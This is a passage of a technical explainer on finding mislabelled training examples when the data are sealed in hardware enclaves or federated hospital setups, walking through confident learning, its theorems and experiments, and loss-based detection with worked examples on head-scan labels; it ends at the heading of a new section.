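# Finding mislabelled training data that no one is allowed to look at

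## Sealed training data and the missing human check

A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as head scans that a radiologist has marked as showing a bleed or not, and some of the labels are wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) reports errors even in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers had presumed to be free of them. It also estimates that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, are labelled with the broader class "projectile". Label-error detection means using a program to look for such mistakes. Because the program does not have the correct labels, it picks out examples whose labels fit badly with what a model has learned from the rest of the data. Normally, a person then looks at those examples and decides whether the labels are wrong.

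Sealed training data are data that approved code can process but no person may read, so no one can check the examples that the code flags as mislabelled. Suppose ten hospitals want to train one model to recognise bleeding on head CT scans, but none may show its patients' scans to the others. Each hospital encrypts its labelled scans and sends them to an enclave, a hardware-protected area on a rented server. Code that all ten approved beforehand trains the model there. Only the model and a few aggregates, such as the number of scans in each class, leave the enclave. If a junior doctor at one hospital labelled forty scans with bleeding as clear, the code may well be able to pick out most of them. The hospital still has the originals and could recheck them, but the list of flagged scans stays in the enclave, so nobody learns which scans to recheck or whether the code was right.

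### What an enclave guarantees

The hardware closes off an enclave, or trusted execution environment, from the rest of the machine, so that neither the operating system nor the person who runs the server can read what is inside. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which data arrive encrypted, the enclave decrypts them, and the program works on the decrypted data. Remote attestation lets a hospital check that it is dealing with a real enclave and the agreed program. The enclave issues a report containing a hash of the running code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The report is signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer endorses, as *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains. Each hospital compares the hash with that of the program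 it approved and, if the two match, releases the key to its scans.

So the hospitals know which code started, and they have good but imperfect grounds for believing that no one read the data. An attacker can sometimes work out secrets from how long a program runs or which memory addresses it accesses, and Li and colleagues list both among the known weaknesses. Attestation also covers only the state of the enclave at launch. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, point out that it doesn't cover what a person types in afterwards, which is why production systems normally block such access. Blocking it protects the scans but also keeps reviewers out.

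Attestation gives no assurance that the labels are correct. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a trusted computer can certify that a given output came from running a given program on a given input, and it can confirm where the input came from. In the paper's example, the computer can establish that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Similarly, it can establish that a scan labelled "no bleed" came from the fourth hospital, but not that the label is correct.

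Federated learning poses the same problem without special hardware. The scans stay at the hospitals, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server repeatedly averages the copies. Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, describe each site as labelling its data "with nobody to cross-check it", which is also true of the enclave. Results may not carry over directly between the two settings, because a federated hospital can run a detector on its own premises and show the flags to its own staff. Doing this in the enclave would require an extra output, which all ten hospitals would have to approve.

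### How labels go wrong

A scan's observed label is the one it has, and its true label is the one it should have. Northcutt and colleagues assume that every example has exactly one true label. That assumption is questionable for a scan on which two good radiologists would disagree, but nearly all the methods depend on it.

A transition matrix describes labelling errors in a table that gives the probability of each observed label for each true class. Here is an invented one for the hospitals, with two kinds of bleed, subdural (under the brain's tough outer membrane) and epidural (outside it).

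| True class | Observed "no bleed" | Observed "subdural" | Observed "epidural" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Subdural | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Epidural | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The noise rate is the share of all examples whose observed label differs from the true one, and it depends on how common each class is as well as on the table. Take 1,000 scans, of which 700 show no bleed, 200 a subdural bleed and 100 an epidural one. The expected number of wrong labels is 700 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.08 + 100 × 0.20, which comes to 14 + 16 + 20 = 50, a noise rate of 5%. One epidural scan in five has a wrong label all the same. (Northcutt and colleagues use "noise rate" for a single entry of the table, so a quoted figure can mean either thing.)

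Label noise is symmetric when a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Random data-entry errors would come close to this, with epidural scans mislabelled "no bleed" about as often as "subdural". The noise in the table above is asymmetric, since epidural scans are mislabelled "subdural" nine times as often as "no bleed". In the most asymmetric case, called a pair flip, all the mislabelled examples in a class get the same wrong label.

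Label noise, symmetric or not, is class-conditional if the probability of an error depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", a difference that a transition matrix captures. But the assumption also implies that every epidural scan has the same 20% risk of being mislabelled, whatever it looks like. Under instance-dependent noise, the risk varies from scan to scan. Radiologists' mistakes are surely at least partly of this kind, since they miss a thin bleed on a blurred image more often than a large one on a sharp image, though both belong to the same class. This makes the errors harder to detect, because the scans most likely to be mislabelled are then also the ones on which a model's predictions are least confident.

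Ten hospitals can also have ten different patterns of labelling errors. Peng and colleagues built an artificial case with twenty contributors and gave each its own pattern of errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Nine of the twenty made only pair flips, but in the pooled data the most common wrong label for a class accounted on average for only 33% of that class's errors. A transition matrix estimated from the pooled data would therefore show diffuse noise rather than the nine contributors' pair flips.

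### Flags, and the person who checks them

A flag is a detector's verdict that an observed label is probably wrong. Suppose a detector runs over the 1,000 scans and flags 60 of them, with this result:

| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 925 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, here 35 out of 60, or 58%. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. Accuracy is not a useful measure, because a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 950 scans out of 1,000.

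In an ordinary project, a radiologist now opens the 60 scans, corrects 35 labels and leaves 25 alone. The noise rate falls from 5% to 1.5%, and the project loses no data. Some teams check labels without any detector. *Learning to diagnose common thorax diseases on chest radiographs from radiology reports* describes how one team checked a Vietnamese collection of chest X-rays. A medical student specialising in radiology inspected a random 5% of the data, and a hospital radiologist double-checked it. Because they were allowed to look at the data, the team could correct the errors they found and draw new samples until they found no errors in a sample.

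Without the radiologist, no one can check the 60 flagged scans and correct their labels. Code can still discard the scans, give them less weight in training, or replace their labels with the model's own predictions. Discarding them leaves 15 wrong labels among 940 scans, a noise rate nearly as low as with the radiologist's corrections, but it also removes 25 correctly labelled scans. If many of those 25 are epidural, the smallest class shrinks further.

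Precision can't be measured either, because filling in the "wrong" and "right" columns of the table requires someone to know the true labels. Code in the enclave can count only the right-hand totals, 60 flagged and 940 not flagged. Those totals would be the same if 5 of the flagged labels were wrong instead of 35.

The radiologist could also recognize when a flagged scan was correctly labelled but difficult to read. A model's score alone does not distinguish such scans from mislabelled ones. Peng and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, and scored every label with a model that had not trained on it. Correct labels averaged only 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a low score was normal even for a correct label. When the researchers combined the score with an estimate of each contributor's class mix and transition matrix, that average rose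 to 0.85. Code can therefore recover part of what the radiologist knew, at least where the errors are class-conditional, as the planted ones were. The researchers could measure the improvement because they had planted the errors themselves. Ten hospitals with an enclave could run the same calculation without ever finding out how well it had worked.

### What exists for sealed data

No published system appears to run ordinary label-error detection on sealed data and flag each suspect label, either by confident learning (which counts probable errors class by class) or by training loss. None appears to do so in enclaves or under secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique in which several parties compute a result from their combined data while learning nothing beyond the result. Researchers know how the detectors perform only from data that somebody could open or data in which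 they had inserted the errors themselves.

Hospital federations have nonetheless found wrong labels by cruder means. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, which covers a project on brain tumours, reports that faulty reference labels at Site 48 produced unusually low validation scores there. The researchers could catch a problem during training only if it was large enough to move the global score, and they found subtler ones afterwards. *Real-world federated learning in radiology* also describes bad data that was noticed only because performance dropped at particular sites, and it recommends manual inspection. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes a cardiac CT project that found an error without opening any images. Comparing the positions of anatomical landmarks across hospitals revealed that someone had swapped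 the identifiers of two points. This worked because hearts are built much alike, so their annotations can be compared across hospitals, whereas a text label such as "subdural" has no geometry to compare.

Tools for auditing data quality across institutions mostly report totals. One from BBMRI-ERIC, the European biobank network, adds random noise to patient counts, then releases the share of patients each quality check affects, rounded to two decimals. An enclave could report its flags the same way, giving 0.06 for the 60 scans above. That would protect the patients well enough, but it would again give only the total and not the individual cells.

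The enclave system closest to this problem is CalTrain, which Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018) describe in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*. It traces a trained model's mistakes back to mislabelled or poisoned examples and relies on contributors to hand over the suspect data. Bing and colleagues list inspecting problem samples as one of the things that people who train models need to do but standard enclaves forbid. They propose a split design in which a person can steer the work while a policy controls what crosses the boundary. It slowed the fine-tuning of language models by less than 5%, but it doesn't let a reviewer see a scan that the policy forbids anyone to see.

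Work on multi-party computation has mostly scored datasets or whole models rather than individual labels. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) estimates how much a whole dataset would reduce a model's error. On handwritten digits with varying amounts of label noise, its private estimate ranked datasets almost exactly as retraining did, with a correlation of 0.96. Xu and colleagues also recognise that a researcher who never sees the training data cannot debug them. Their solution is to share the data openly after the sale, which is impossible when the data must stay sealed. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this sort of appraisal to large transformer models and takes about two hours for one batch of data. *SafeNet* (2022) filters whole models by their accuracy.

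Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) designed *UTrace* to rank contributors, rather than individual examples, by their responsibility for a particular misclassification. They warn that scores for individual examples could let an outsider work out whether a given record was in the training data. The same objection applies to any list of flags that leaves an enclave, so sending each hospital its own suspect examples carries this risk if anyone else could see the list.

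The parts of a label-level detector exist separately. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) scores each example by how much it helps a nearest-neighbour classifier, and uses low scores to find mislabelled data. It adds random noise to protect individual records and leaves a multi-party version to future work. In *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then built a multi-party protocol for the closely related KNN-Shapley score, to divide revenue among data sellers. Using that protocol to find wrong labels looks like a small extension, but nobody seems to have published it.

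The computation required may be part of the reason. Most enclaves in use run on ordinary processors, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says full training inside one is often impractical for large models. Scoring each label with a model that never trained on it requires training more than one model.

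## Confident learning: counting probable errors class by class

A program can sort examples by how badly each label fits a model's prediction, but the sorted list has no cut-off. *Label Errors* (2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, points out that someone would have to check labels by hand to learn how many are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues' method, confident learning, instead estimates how many examples carry one label but belong to another class, for every pair of classes. It then flags about that many.

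The method needs only the observed labels and a table of predicted probabilities, with one row per example and one column per class. Any classifier that produces such a table will work. Northcutt and colleagues mostly used deep networks, but they used logistic regression, a simpler model, for a set of Amazon reviews.

### Predictions from a model that has not seen the label

A model that trained on a wrong label may memorise it and then give that label a high probability. Confident learning therefore uses out-of-fold predictions, in which the probabilities for an example come from a model that did not train on that example's label. These predictions usually come from cross-validation. With the 1,000 head scans, the code would split the data at random into four folds of 250, train a model on three of them and use it to predict the fourth. It would repeat this until each fold had been held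 out once, so that every scan gets one prediction, and then discard the four models.

A model trained on other data can replace cross-validation if it already recognises the same classes. Northcutt and colleagues did this for WebVision, a collection of over a million web images in 1,000 classes, using a network trained on ImageNet and not on WebVision's labels. Finding the suspect labels then took three minutes on a laptop.

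Out-of-fold prediction protects only against the influence of an example's own label. If a patient has two scans with the same wrong label in different folds, each can still distort the prediction for the other. The ten hospitals should therefore keep all of a patient's scans in one fold. This doesn't help when a whole hospital consistently makes the same mistake, because about three quarters of that hospital's scans are in the training data for every prediction.

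### Thresholds and the confident joint

Write p_x(j) for the out-of-fold probability that example x has label j. The probability for the label that x actually carries is its self-confidence. Each class j gets a threshold t_j, which is the average self-confidence of the examples labelled j:

t_j = (sum of p_x(j) over all examples labelled j) ÷ (number of examples labelled j)

An example then counts as probably belonging to class j if p_x(j) is at least t_j. For instance, a scan is probably subdural if the model's subdural probability for it is at least the average for scans with that label. This average adjusts to the model's confidence in each class, whereas a fixed threshold such as 0.5 would be too low for a class about which the model is overconfident and too high for a rare class to which it assigns low probabilities.

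The counts go into a table called the confident joint. Its entry C[i][j] is the number of examples that have observed label i and probably belong to class j. Diagonal entries count labels that look right, and the others count probable errors. An example that passes the thresholds of several classes is counted under the most probable of them, and an example that passes none is left out.

Eight items are enough to see this work. Four have the label A and four the label B.

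| Item | Observed label | p(A) | p(B) | Threshold passed | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | 0.10 | A | C[A][A] |
| 2 | A | 0.80 | 0.20 | A | C[A][A] |
| 3 | A | 0.85 | 0.15 | A | C[A][A] |
| 4 | A | 0.25 | 0.75 | B | C[A][B] |
| 5 | B | 0.30 | 0.70 | B | C[B][B] |
| 6 | B | 0.32 | 0.68 | B | C[B][B] |
| 7 | B | 0.38 | 0.62 | B | C[B][B] |
| 8 | B | 0.60 | 0.40 | none | nowhere |

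The threshold for A is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.70, and the threshold for B is (0.70 + 0.68 + 0.62 + 0.40) ÷ 4 = 0.60. The confident joint is therefore [[3, 1], [0, 3]], and item 4 is the one probable error.

The model gives item 8 a probability of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, so a rule that flags every label other than the most probable class would flag it. Confident learning does not flag it, because 0.60 is low for an A (items labelled A average 0.70) and 0.40 is low for a B. The MIT slides mark an item of this kind as out of distribution, meaning that it may belong to none of the classes, though it could just as well be an ordinary hard case.

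The next step scales the counts to the whole dataset, because the confident joint contains seven items and the dataset eight. The code divides each row by its total and multiplies it by the share of all examples that have that label:

Q[i][j] = (C[i][j] ÷ total of row i in C) × (number of examples labelled i ÷ number of all examples)

Row A becomes 3/4 × 4/8 = 0.375 and 1/4 × 4/8 = 0.125. Row B becomes 0 and 3/3 × 4/8 = 0.5. Q estimates the joint distribution, which is the share of the data with each combination of observed and true label. Its off-diagonal entries add up to the estimated noise rate, here 12.5%. Adding up the columns gives the estimated true class sizes, 37.5% A and 62.5% B, and dividing each entry by its column total gives an estimated transition matrix. For example, an estimated one in five true Bs carries the label A (0.125 ÷ 0.625).

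The scaling treats item 8, which wasn't counted, as correctly labelled because all the counted items in row B looked right. If item 8 is really an A, the true noise rate is 25%, twice the estimate.

Northcutt and colleagues also leave a small ambiguity about how to break ties when an example passes several thresholds. Their formula assigns the example to the most probable of the classes whose thresholds it passed, while their pseudocode assigns it to the most probable of all classes. Suppose a scan gets 0.40 for "no bleed", 0.35 for "subdural" and 0.25 for "epidural", and the thresholds are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20. The formula puts it under "subdural", while the pseudocode puts it under "no bleed", even though it missed that threshold. Hospitals that approve a program by its hash are approving one of these two rules, and nobody will see afterwards which scans that rule moved.

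### From counts to flags, and from flags to a new model

The examples counted off the diagonal of the confident joint are suspected label errors. Northcutt and colleagues use them as one way to choose what to remove, and propose others that start from the scaled table Q.

The difference shows when many examples go uncounted. Suppose 97 scans have the label "epidural". The code counts 60 as probably epidural and 10 as probably subdural, and the other 27 pass no threshold. Flagging straight from the confident joint flags 10 scans. Scaling the counts to cover all 97 scans raises the estimated number of errors to 10/70 × 97, or about 14. Pruning by class then flags the 14 "epidural" scans with the lowest self-confidence, regardless of which other class they resemble. Pruning by noise rate takes each pair of classes in turn and here flags the 14 scans for which the probability of "subdural" exceeds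 that of "epidural" by the most. Either method may flag some of the 27 uncounted scans. The most cautious variant flags a scan only if both methods pick it.

Northcutt and colleagues recommend flagging examples directly from the confident joint, because their theorems cover that variant. Cleanlab, the software that grew out of the paper, prunes by noise rate by default, according to the documentation for its *filter* module. It also has a setting for the minimum number of examples to leave in each class, which is one by default and keeps rare classes from being pruned away.

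After removing the flagged examples, the code trains a new model on the rest. Removal changes the balance between classes, so the code weights each remaining example of class i by the estimated true share of class i divided by Q[i][i], the estimated share of all examples that are correctly labelled i. In the eight-item case, the weight is 0.375 ÷ 0.375 = 1 for A and 0.625 ÷ 0.5 = 1.25 for B. Removing item 4 leaves three As and four Bs, and the weights make the four Bs count as five, which restores the estimated split of three to five. If item 8 is really an A, though, the true split is four to four, and the weights move the training set further from it.

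### When the count is exactly right

Northcutt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. Their theorems are easiest to follow with the transition matrix T from the ten hospitals, where T[k][j] is the probability that an example of true class k gets the observed label j. For example, T[epidural][subdural] is 0.18.

Theorem 1 is about a model with ideal probabilities, and "ideal" has an unusual meaning here. An ideal model does not recognise an epidural bleed with certainty. It predicts the label that the scan is likely to carry, errors included, so for every epidural scan it gives 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80, the epidural row of the matrix. In symbols, p_x(j) = T[k][j] for every example x of true class k and every label j. The theorem also requires each diagonal entry T[k][k] to be the largest in its row and in its column. Along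 the row, this means that epidural scans get the label "epidural" more often than any other. Down the column, it means that an epidural scan is more likely to get the label "epidural" than a scan of any other class is. (Northcutt and colleagues lay the matrix out the other way round, so their rows are the columns here.)

Under these premises, C[i][j] counts exactly the examples with observed label i and true label j, and Q equals the true joint distribution apart from rounding.

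The reason is short. With ideal probabilities, the threshold t_j is a weighted average of column j of the matrix:

t_j = sum over k of T[k][j] × (share of the examples labelled j that truly belong to class k)

The threshold for class j is an average of entries in column j of T, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, T[j][j]. Every example that truly belongs to class j therefore reaches the threshold for j. If an example also reaches another class's threshold, it is assigned to the class with the higher probability, which is still j because T[j][j] is also the largest entry in its row.

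For the hospitals' 1,000 scans, the thresholds are 0.97 for "no bleed", 0.83 for "subdural" and 0.67 for "epidural". An epidural scan has probabilities of 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80, so it passes only the epidural threshold, whatever its label. An ideal model would therefore identify all 50 wrong labels.

An intermediate result covers one way in which real models fall short of the ideal. Suppose the model is systematically overconfident about a class, so that all its probabilities for that class are stretched and shifted by the same amounts: p_x(j) = a_j × T[k][j] + b_j. The threshold is an average of these probabilities, so it stretches and shifts with them, and every comparison gives the same result as before. (The paper allows a_j to be any real number, but the argument needs it to be positive, since a negative one would reverse the comparison.) By contrast, the plain highest-probability rule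 assigns every example to one class if that class's probabilities all rise far enough.

Theorem 2 allows a separate error for every example and class. Let p_x(j) = T[k][j] + e_x(j), and let m_j be the average of the errors e_x(j) over all examples. The theorem requires the errors to be spread evenly around m_j and to stay within a limit:

|e_x(j) − m_j| < |T[k][j] − t_j|

If, in addition, no example passes two thresholds and each T[j][j] is the largest entry in its column, the count is again correct, up to rounding and given enough data. The average error m_j shifts the threshold and the probabilities together, and the remaining error is by assumption too small to move any example across the threshold. The premise therefore nearly assumes the conclusion, but the theorem adds a measure of how much error the method can tolerate.

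That amount varies a good deal. MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), the slides of a follow-up lecture, uses an ideal probability of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.6, so the model's probability can be a third too low. The hospitals' limit is much tighter. A scan without a bleed has an ideal probability of 0.98 for "no bleed", and the threshold is 0.969, so the model's error on such a scan can differ from its average error by little more than one percentage point. The cleaner a class is, the closer its threshold is to the ideal probability and the tighter the limit.

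### Which premises sealed data can test

Both theorems assume class-conditional noise, and they need some assumption about how labels go wrong. A low probability can mean that either the label or the model is wrong, and as the first MIT lecture explains, the two cases can't be told apart without such an assumption.

Statistical tests for label noise exist, but they don't show whether the noise is instance-dependent, which the hospitals would need to know. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) introduced what it describes as the first test of its kind, and *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) develops the approach. According to the later paper, the test decides whether the noise is uniform or differs between classes. Rejecting uniform noise therefore leaves open whether the noise is instance-dependent. Both tests also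 require anchor points, examples that could about equally well belong to either of two classes. The 2021 paper proposes that clinical experts choose them, which each hospital's doctors could do before encrypting the scans.

If this premise is wrong, confident learning can greatly undercount errors. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned document pages sorted into categories, and a full review of its 40,000 test pages found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them. In the experiments in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), confident learning estimated between 2.0 and 6.0%, depending on the model, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. The experiments do not isolate the cause, but this result is what one would expect if people mislabel mainly the pages that also confuse a model, because such pages tend to pass no threshold.

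The premise holds even less well when hospitals with different patterns of error are pooled. The code could build a separate confident joint for each hospital, but a hospital with eight epidural scans would then get an epidural threshold averaged over only eight numbers.

The code can check whether its estimated transition matrix has a dominant diagonal, meaning that the diagonal entries are the largest. This check is circular, because the estimate is only known to be right if the true matrix has a dominant diagonal. Suppose most epidural scans at all ten hospitals are labelled "subdural". A model trained on them learns that such scans are subdural, so its out-of-fold predictions agree with the wrong labels, and the estimated matrix may still have a dominant diagonal. The radiologists are better placed to judge whether the premise holds. They may well be confident, from knowledge outside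 the sealed data, that their colleagues recognise an epidural bleed more often than not.

Nobody can check directly whether the prediction error stays within the theorem's limit, because that limit depends on the true transition matrix. But if the theorem applies, every example lands in exactly one cell of the confident joint, so an example that lands in no cell means that at least one premise is false. The code can count these examples inside the enclave and release only the total. In the eight-item case the total is one, so the theorem doesn't apply.

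By this standard, the guarantee of exact results will almost never apply. It requires every correctly labelled example to reach its class's threshold, which is the class's average self-confidence, so only mislabelled examples may fall below the average. In a class with no wrong labels, every example would need the same probability, since otherwise some would be below average. No real classifier behaves like that on medical scans. The method can still be useful, because it usually just leaves an uncounted example's label undetermined. But a large uncounted share is a warning that the scaling step has filled in much of the estimate. A small share is only weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the model can assign high probabilities to the wrong classes for every example counted.

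**No ties.** This is easy to check because the code counts the examples that pass more than one threshold. Often the count isn't needed. The probabilities for an example add up to 1, so if two classes have thresholds that add up to more than 1, no example can pass both. In the eight-item case they add up to 1.30. Ties become a problem when a model spreads its probability thinly over many classes and the thresholds are low.

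### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding errors to its labels. They flipped labels according to randomly generated transition matrices, so the noise was class-conditional by construction. They made 20%, 40% or 70% of the labels wrong and varied how concentrated the errors were, from a setting where every possible confusion between classes occurred to one where 60% of them never did. They used four-fold cross-validation with a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, and averaged the results over ten runs.

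The table gives the results for finding wrong labels. It combines the published figures for the most diffuse and the most concentrated noise.

| What gets flagged | Precision, 20% noise | Recall, 20% noise | Precision, 40% noise | Recall, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label is not the most probable class | 56–58% | 97–98% | 70–74% | 90–97% |
| Off the diagonal of the confident joint | 67–70% | 86–88% | 77–78% | 84–91% |
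| Pruning by class | 64–65% | 93–96% | 74–76% | 85–94% |
| Pruning by noise rate | 65–68% | 93–94% | 79–82% | 82–88% |
| Both kinds of pruning | 67–69% | 90–93% | 79–82% | 78–87% |

The thresholds raise precision but lower recall, as they did with item 8. At 20% noise, flagging from the confident joint has about eleven points more precision than the plain rule in the first row, and about eleven points less recall. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 20% noise means 10,000 wrong labels. At a recall of 86% and a precision of 67%, the code flags roughly 12,800 labels, of which 8,600 are wrong and 4,200 are right. Discarding them all lowers the noise rate from 20% to about 4%, but also removes a tenth of the correct labels.

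This trade-off improved the final model's accuracy. At 20% noise, a network trained on the spoiled labels classified 78 to 79% of the test images correctly, compared with 90 to 91% after cleaning. At 40% noise, cleaning raised accuracy from around 60% to between 85 and 87%.

At 70% noise the method broke down. Accuracy was between 31 and 42% after cleaning, against 27 to 30% without it, and the seven rival methods did no better. With only three labels in ten correct, a class can easily have more labels of one wrong kind than right ones, so the diagonal no longer dominates. Northcutt and colleagues could see the failure because they had left the test labels unchanged. The hospitals' held-out scans would be labelled by the same radiologists as the training scans and have the same errors, so a similar failure could go unnoticed.

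The accuracy of the estimated joint distribution matters because an enclave might release it. Northcutt and colleagues print the true and estimated tables for one hard case, with 40% noise and concentrated label errors. They report that over 80% of the entries are within half a percentage point of the truth. But small errors across a hundred entries add up. The diagonal of the estimated table sums to about 51%, which implies a noise rate of 49% instead of 40%.

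The estimate can be much less accurate for single classes. In the true table, about three quarters of the images labelled "airplane" are airplanes. In the estimate, only about a quarter are, and nearly half are automobiles. The planted noise had given almost a third of all airplanes the label "automobile", so the network learned to associate airplanes with that label, and correct "airplane" labels were counted as errors.

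In the same table, more frogs carried the label "dog" (39%) than "frog" (29%), which violates the row condition of Theorem 1. An ideal model would give every frog 0.39 for "dog" and 0.29 for "frog". The thresholds are about 0.37 and 0.23, so every frog would pass both, and the tie rule would count them all as dogs. Theorem 2 can drop the row condition only because it rules out ties. The theorems' premises are sufficient for good results but not necessary. The actual network was not ideal in this sense, and it did considerably better with frogs because it could tell many of them from dogs despite their labels.

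These results are old and come from an old network. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran confident learning with a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Over eleven sets of noisy image labels, some with human errors and some with planted ones, its flags had an average precision of 85%, and it flagged 93% as many labels as there were errors. It also flagged 4.6% of the original CIFAR-100 labels, which they treated as clean.

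Even with better models, the method is still weak on similar classes. When Li, Fan and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to a single similar class, precision dropped to 77% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100. Most of the wrong labels on the hospitals' epidural scans are "subdural", which is the same kind of noise, though at half the rate.

### Running it in an enclave

Every step so far is arithmetic on data already in the enclave, so everything except the review of the flags can run there. But the hospitals have to choose the number of folds, the pruning rule, how to handle ties and the minimum class size before they approve the program. By contrast, a team with access to its data can try one kind of pruning, look at what it removed and switch to another.

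The confident joint itself could be worth releasing. It is a table of counts with one cell per pair of classes, and some problems are visible in it without any images. Among the largest off-diagonal entries for ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues found 539 images labelled "tub" that probably belonged under "bathtub", and 417 labelled "maillot" that belonged in another class with the same name. If the hospitals' table showed many probable errors in both directions between "subdural" and "epidural", they could compare their written definitions. A cell with only one or two scans in it might identify a patient, so the code would have to suppress or blur small counts.

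The counting takes very little computation. For n examples and m classes, the number of operations is proportional to m² + nm, and counting for the whole of ImageNet took three minutes on an ordinary processor. Most of the computation goes into the predictions. Four folds require four training runs on three quarters of the data each, which is equivalent to three full runs. Training the final model adds another, so the hospitals would need about four runs' worth of computation instead of one. On a machine with four graphics cards, Northcutt and colleagues needed an hour for cross-validation on CIFAR-10, less than a minute to find the errors and an hour to retrain. Li, Fan and colleagues kept their four extra runs short and needed about 23 minutes on one card, whereas their own detector runs on a finished model in 14 seconds.

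Training a large model even once inside an enclave can be impractical, so needing four times the computation may rule out confident learning. One way to reduce the computation is to use a small classifier for the out-of-fold predictions and train the large model only once, on the cleaned data. This works because the two models don't have to be related, although a weaker classifier will leave more scans uncounted. Another way is to use a detector that needs no cross-validation. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared detectors with and without out-of-fold predictions on image and tabular data. No detector was best in every case, but most detectors other than confident learning did better with the predictions a model makes for its own training examples during a single ordinary training run.

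## Loss-based detection and the problem of memorised errors

Detectors that manage with a single training run mostly work from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For one example and the usual cross-entropy loss, it is

ℓ = −log p(observed label)

A scan whose label gets a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.11, and one whose label gets 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. The loss is therefore self-confidence on another scale. Loss-based detectors differ from confident learning in that the model scores the same labels it was trained on.

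### Why wrong labels start with a high loss

Of the hospitals' 200 subdural scans, 184 are labelled correctly and 16 are not. Each scan pushes the model's weights towards its own label. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, a 2020 paper, shows that the label affects this push only through the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. If the untrained model gives each of the three classes a probability of one third, each scan's push is about 0.67, for a total of 123 from the right labels and 11 from the wrong ones. The model therefore learns what a subdural bleed looks like and gives the 16 wrong labels low probabilities, so their loss is high.

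The wrong labels then begin to push harder in total than the correct ones. Once the network gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, each pushes with only 0.05, or 9 in total. The 16 wrong labels, at a probability of 0.05, push with 0.95 each, or about 15 in total. (These totals are only a rough guide, since the pushes act on different weights.) A large network has enough weights to fit the wrong labels one by one, using details peculiar to each scan. Their loss then falls until it is similar to that of the correctly labelled scans.

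Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) provided early evidence in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learn shared patterns first. They trained a small network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run, while examples in random data differed much less. But correctly labelled examples also vary in difficulty, so a high early loss can indicate a hard scan as well as a wrong label.

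### From losses to flags

The small-loss rule treats examples with a small loss as correctly labelled and the rest as suspect. *ChronoSelect* (2025), a method for training on noisy labels, describes the rule as a cornerstone of the field. The rule needs a cut-off, but the hospitals don't know what share of their labels is wrong. If they knew it was 5%, the code could flag the 50 scans with the highest loss.

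A mixture model finds a cut-off from the losses themselves. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, fit two bell curves to the losses, one for a low-loss group and one for a high-loss group. Each curve has a mean μ, a spread σ and a share π of the examples. The probability that example i belongs to the low-loss group is

w_i = π₁N(ℓ_i; μ₁, σ₁) ÷ [π₁N(ℓ_i; μ₁, σ₁) + π₂N(ℓ_i; μ₂, σ₂)]

where N is the height of a bell curve at the loss ℓ_i. *DivideMix* treats an example as correctly labelled if w_i is at least 0.5. Suppose the low-loss group has 90% of the scans, a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.2, and the high-loss group has a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 0.8. A scan with a loss of 0.8 then has w = 0.55 and keeps its label, while one with a loss of 0.9 has w = 0.17 and gets a flag. In terms of probabilities, the cut-off lies between 0.45 and 0.41.

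The fit produces two groups whether or not any labels are wrong. If every scan were labelled correctly, the high-loss group would consist of the hard scans, and no one at the hospitals could look at them and discover that their labels were right.

The mixture also depends on timing. *DivideMix* first trains on all labels for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. This works for symmetric noise, but with 40% asymmetric noise the network had already fitted many wrong labels and most losses were close to zero, so the two curves could no longer separate wrong labels from correct ones. Li, Socher and Hoi therefore penalise very confident predictions during this initial training. They also train two networks and let each divide the data for the other. A single network would reinforce its own mistakes, because it would keep training on any wrong label that landed in the low-loss group and so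 lower its loss further.

### Scores that cover the whole training run

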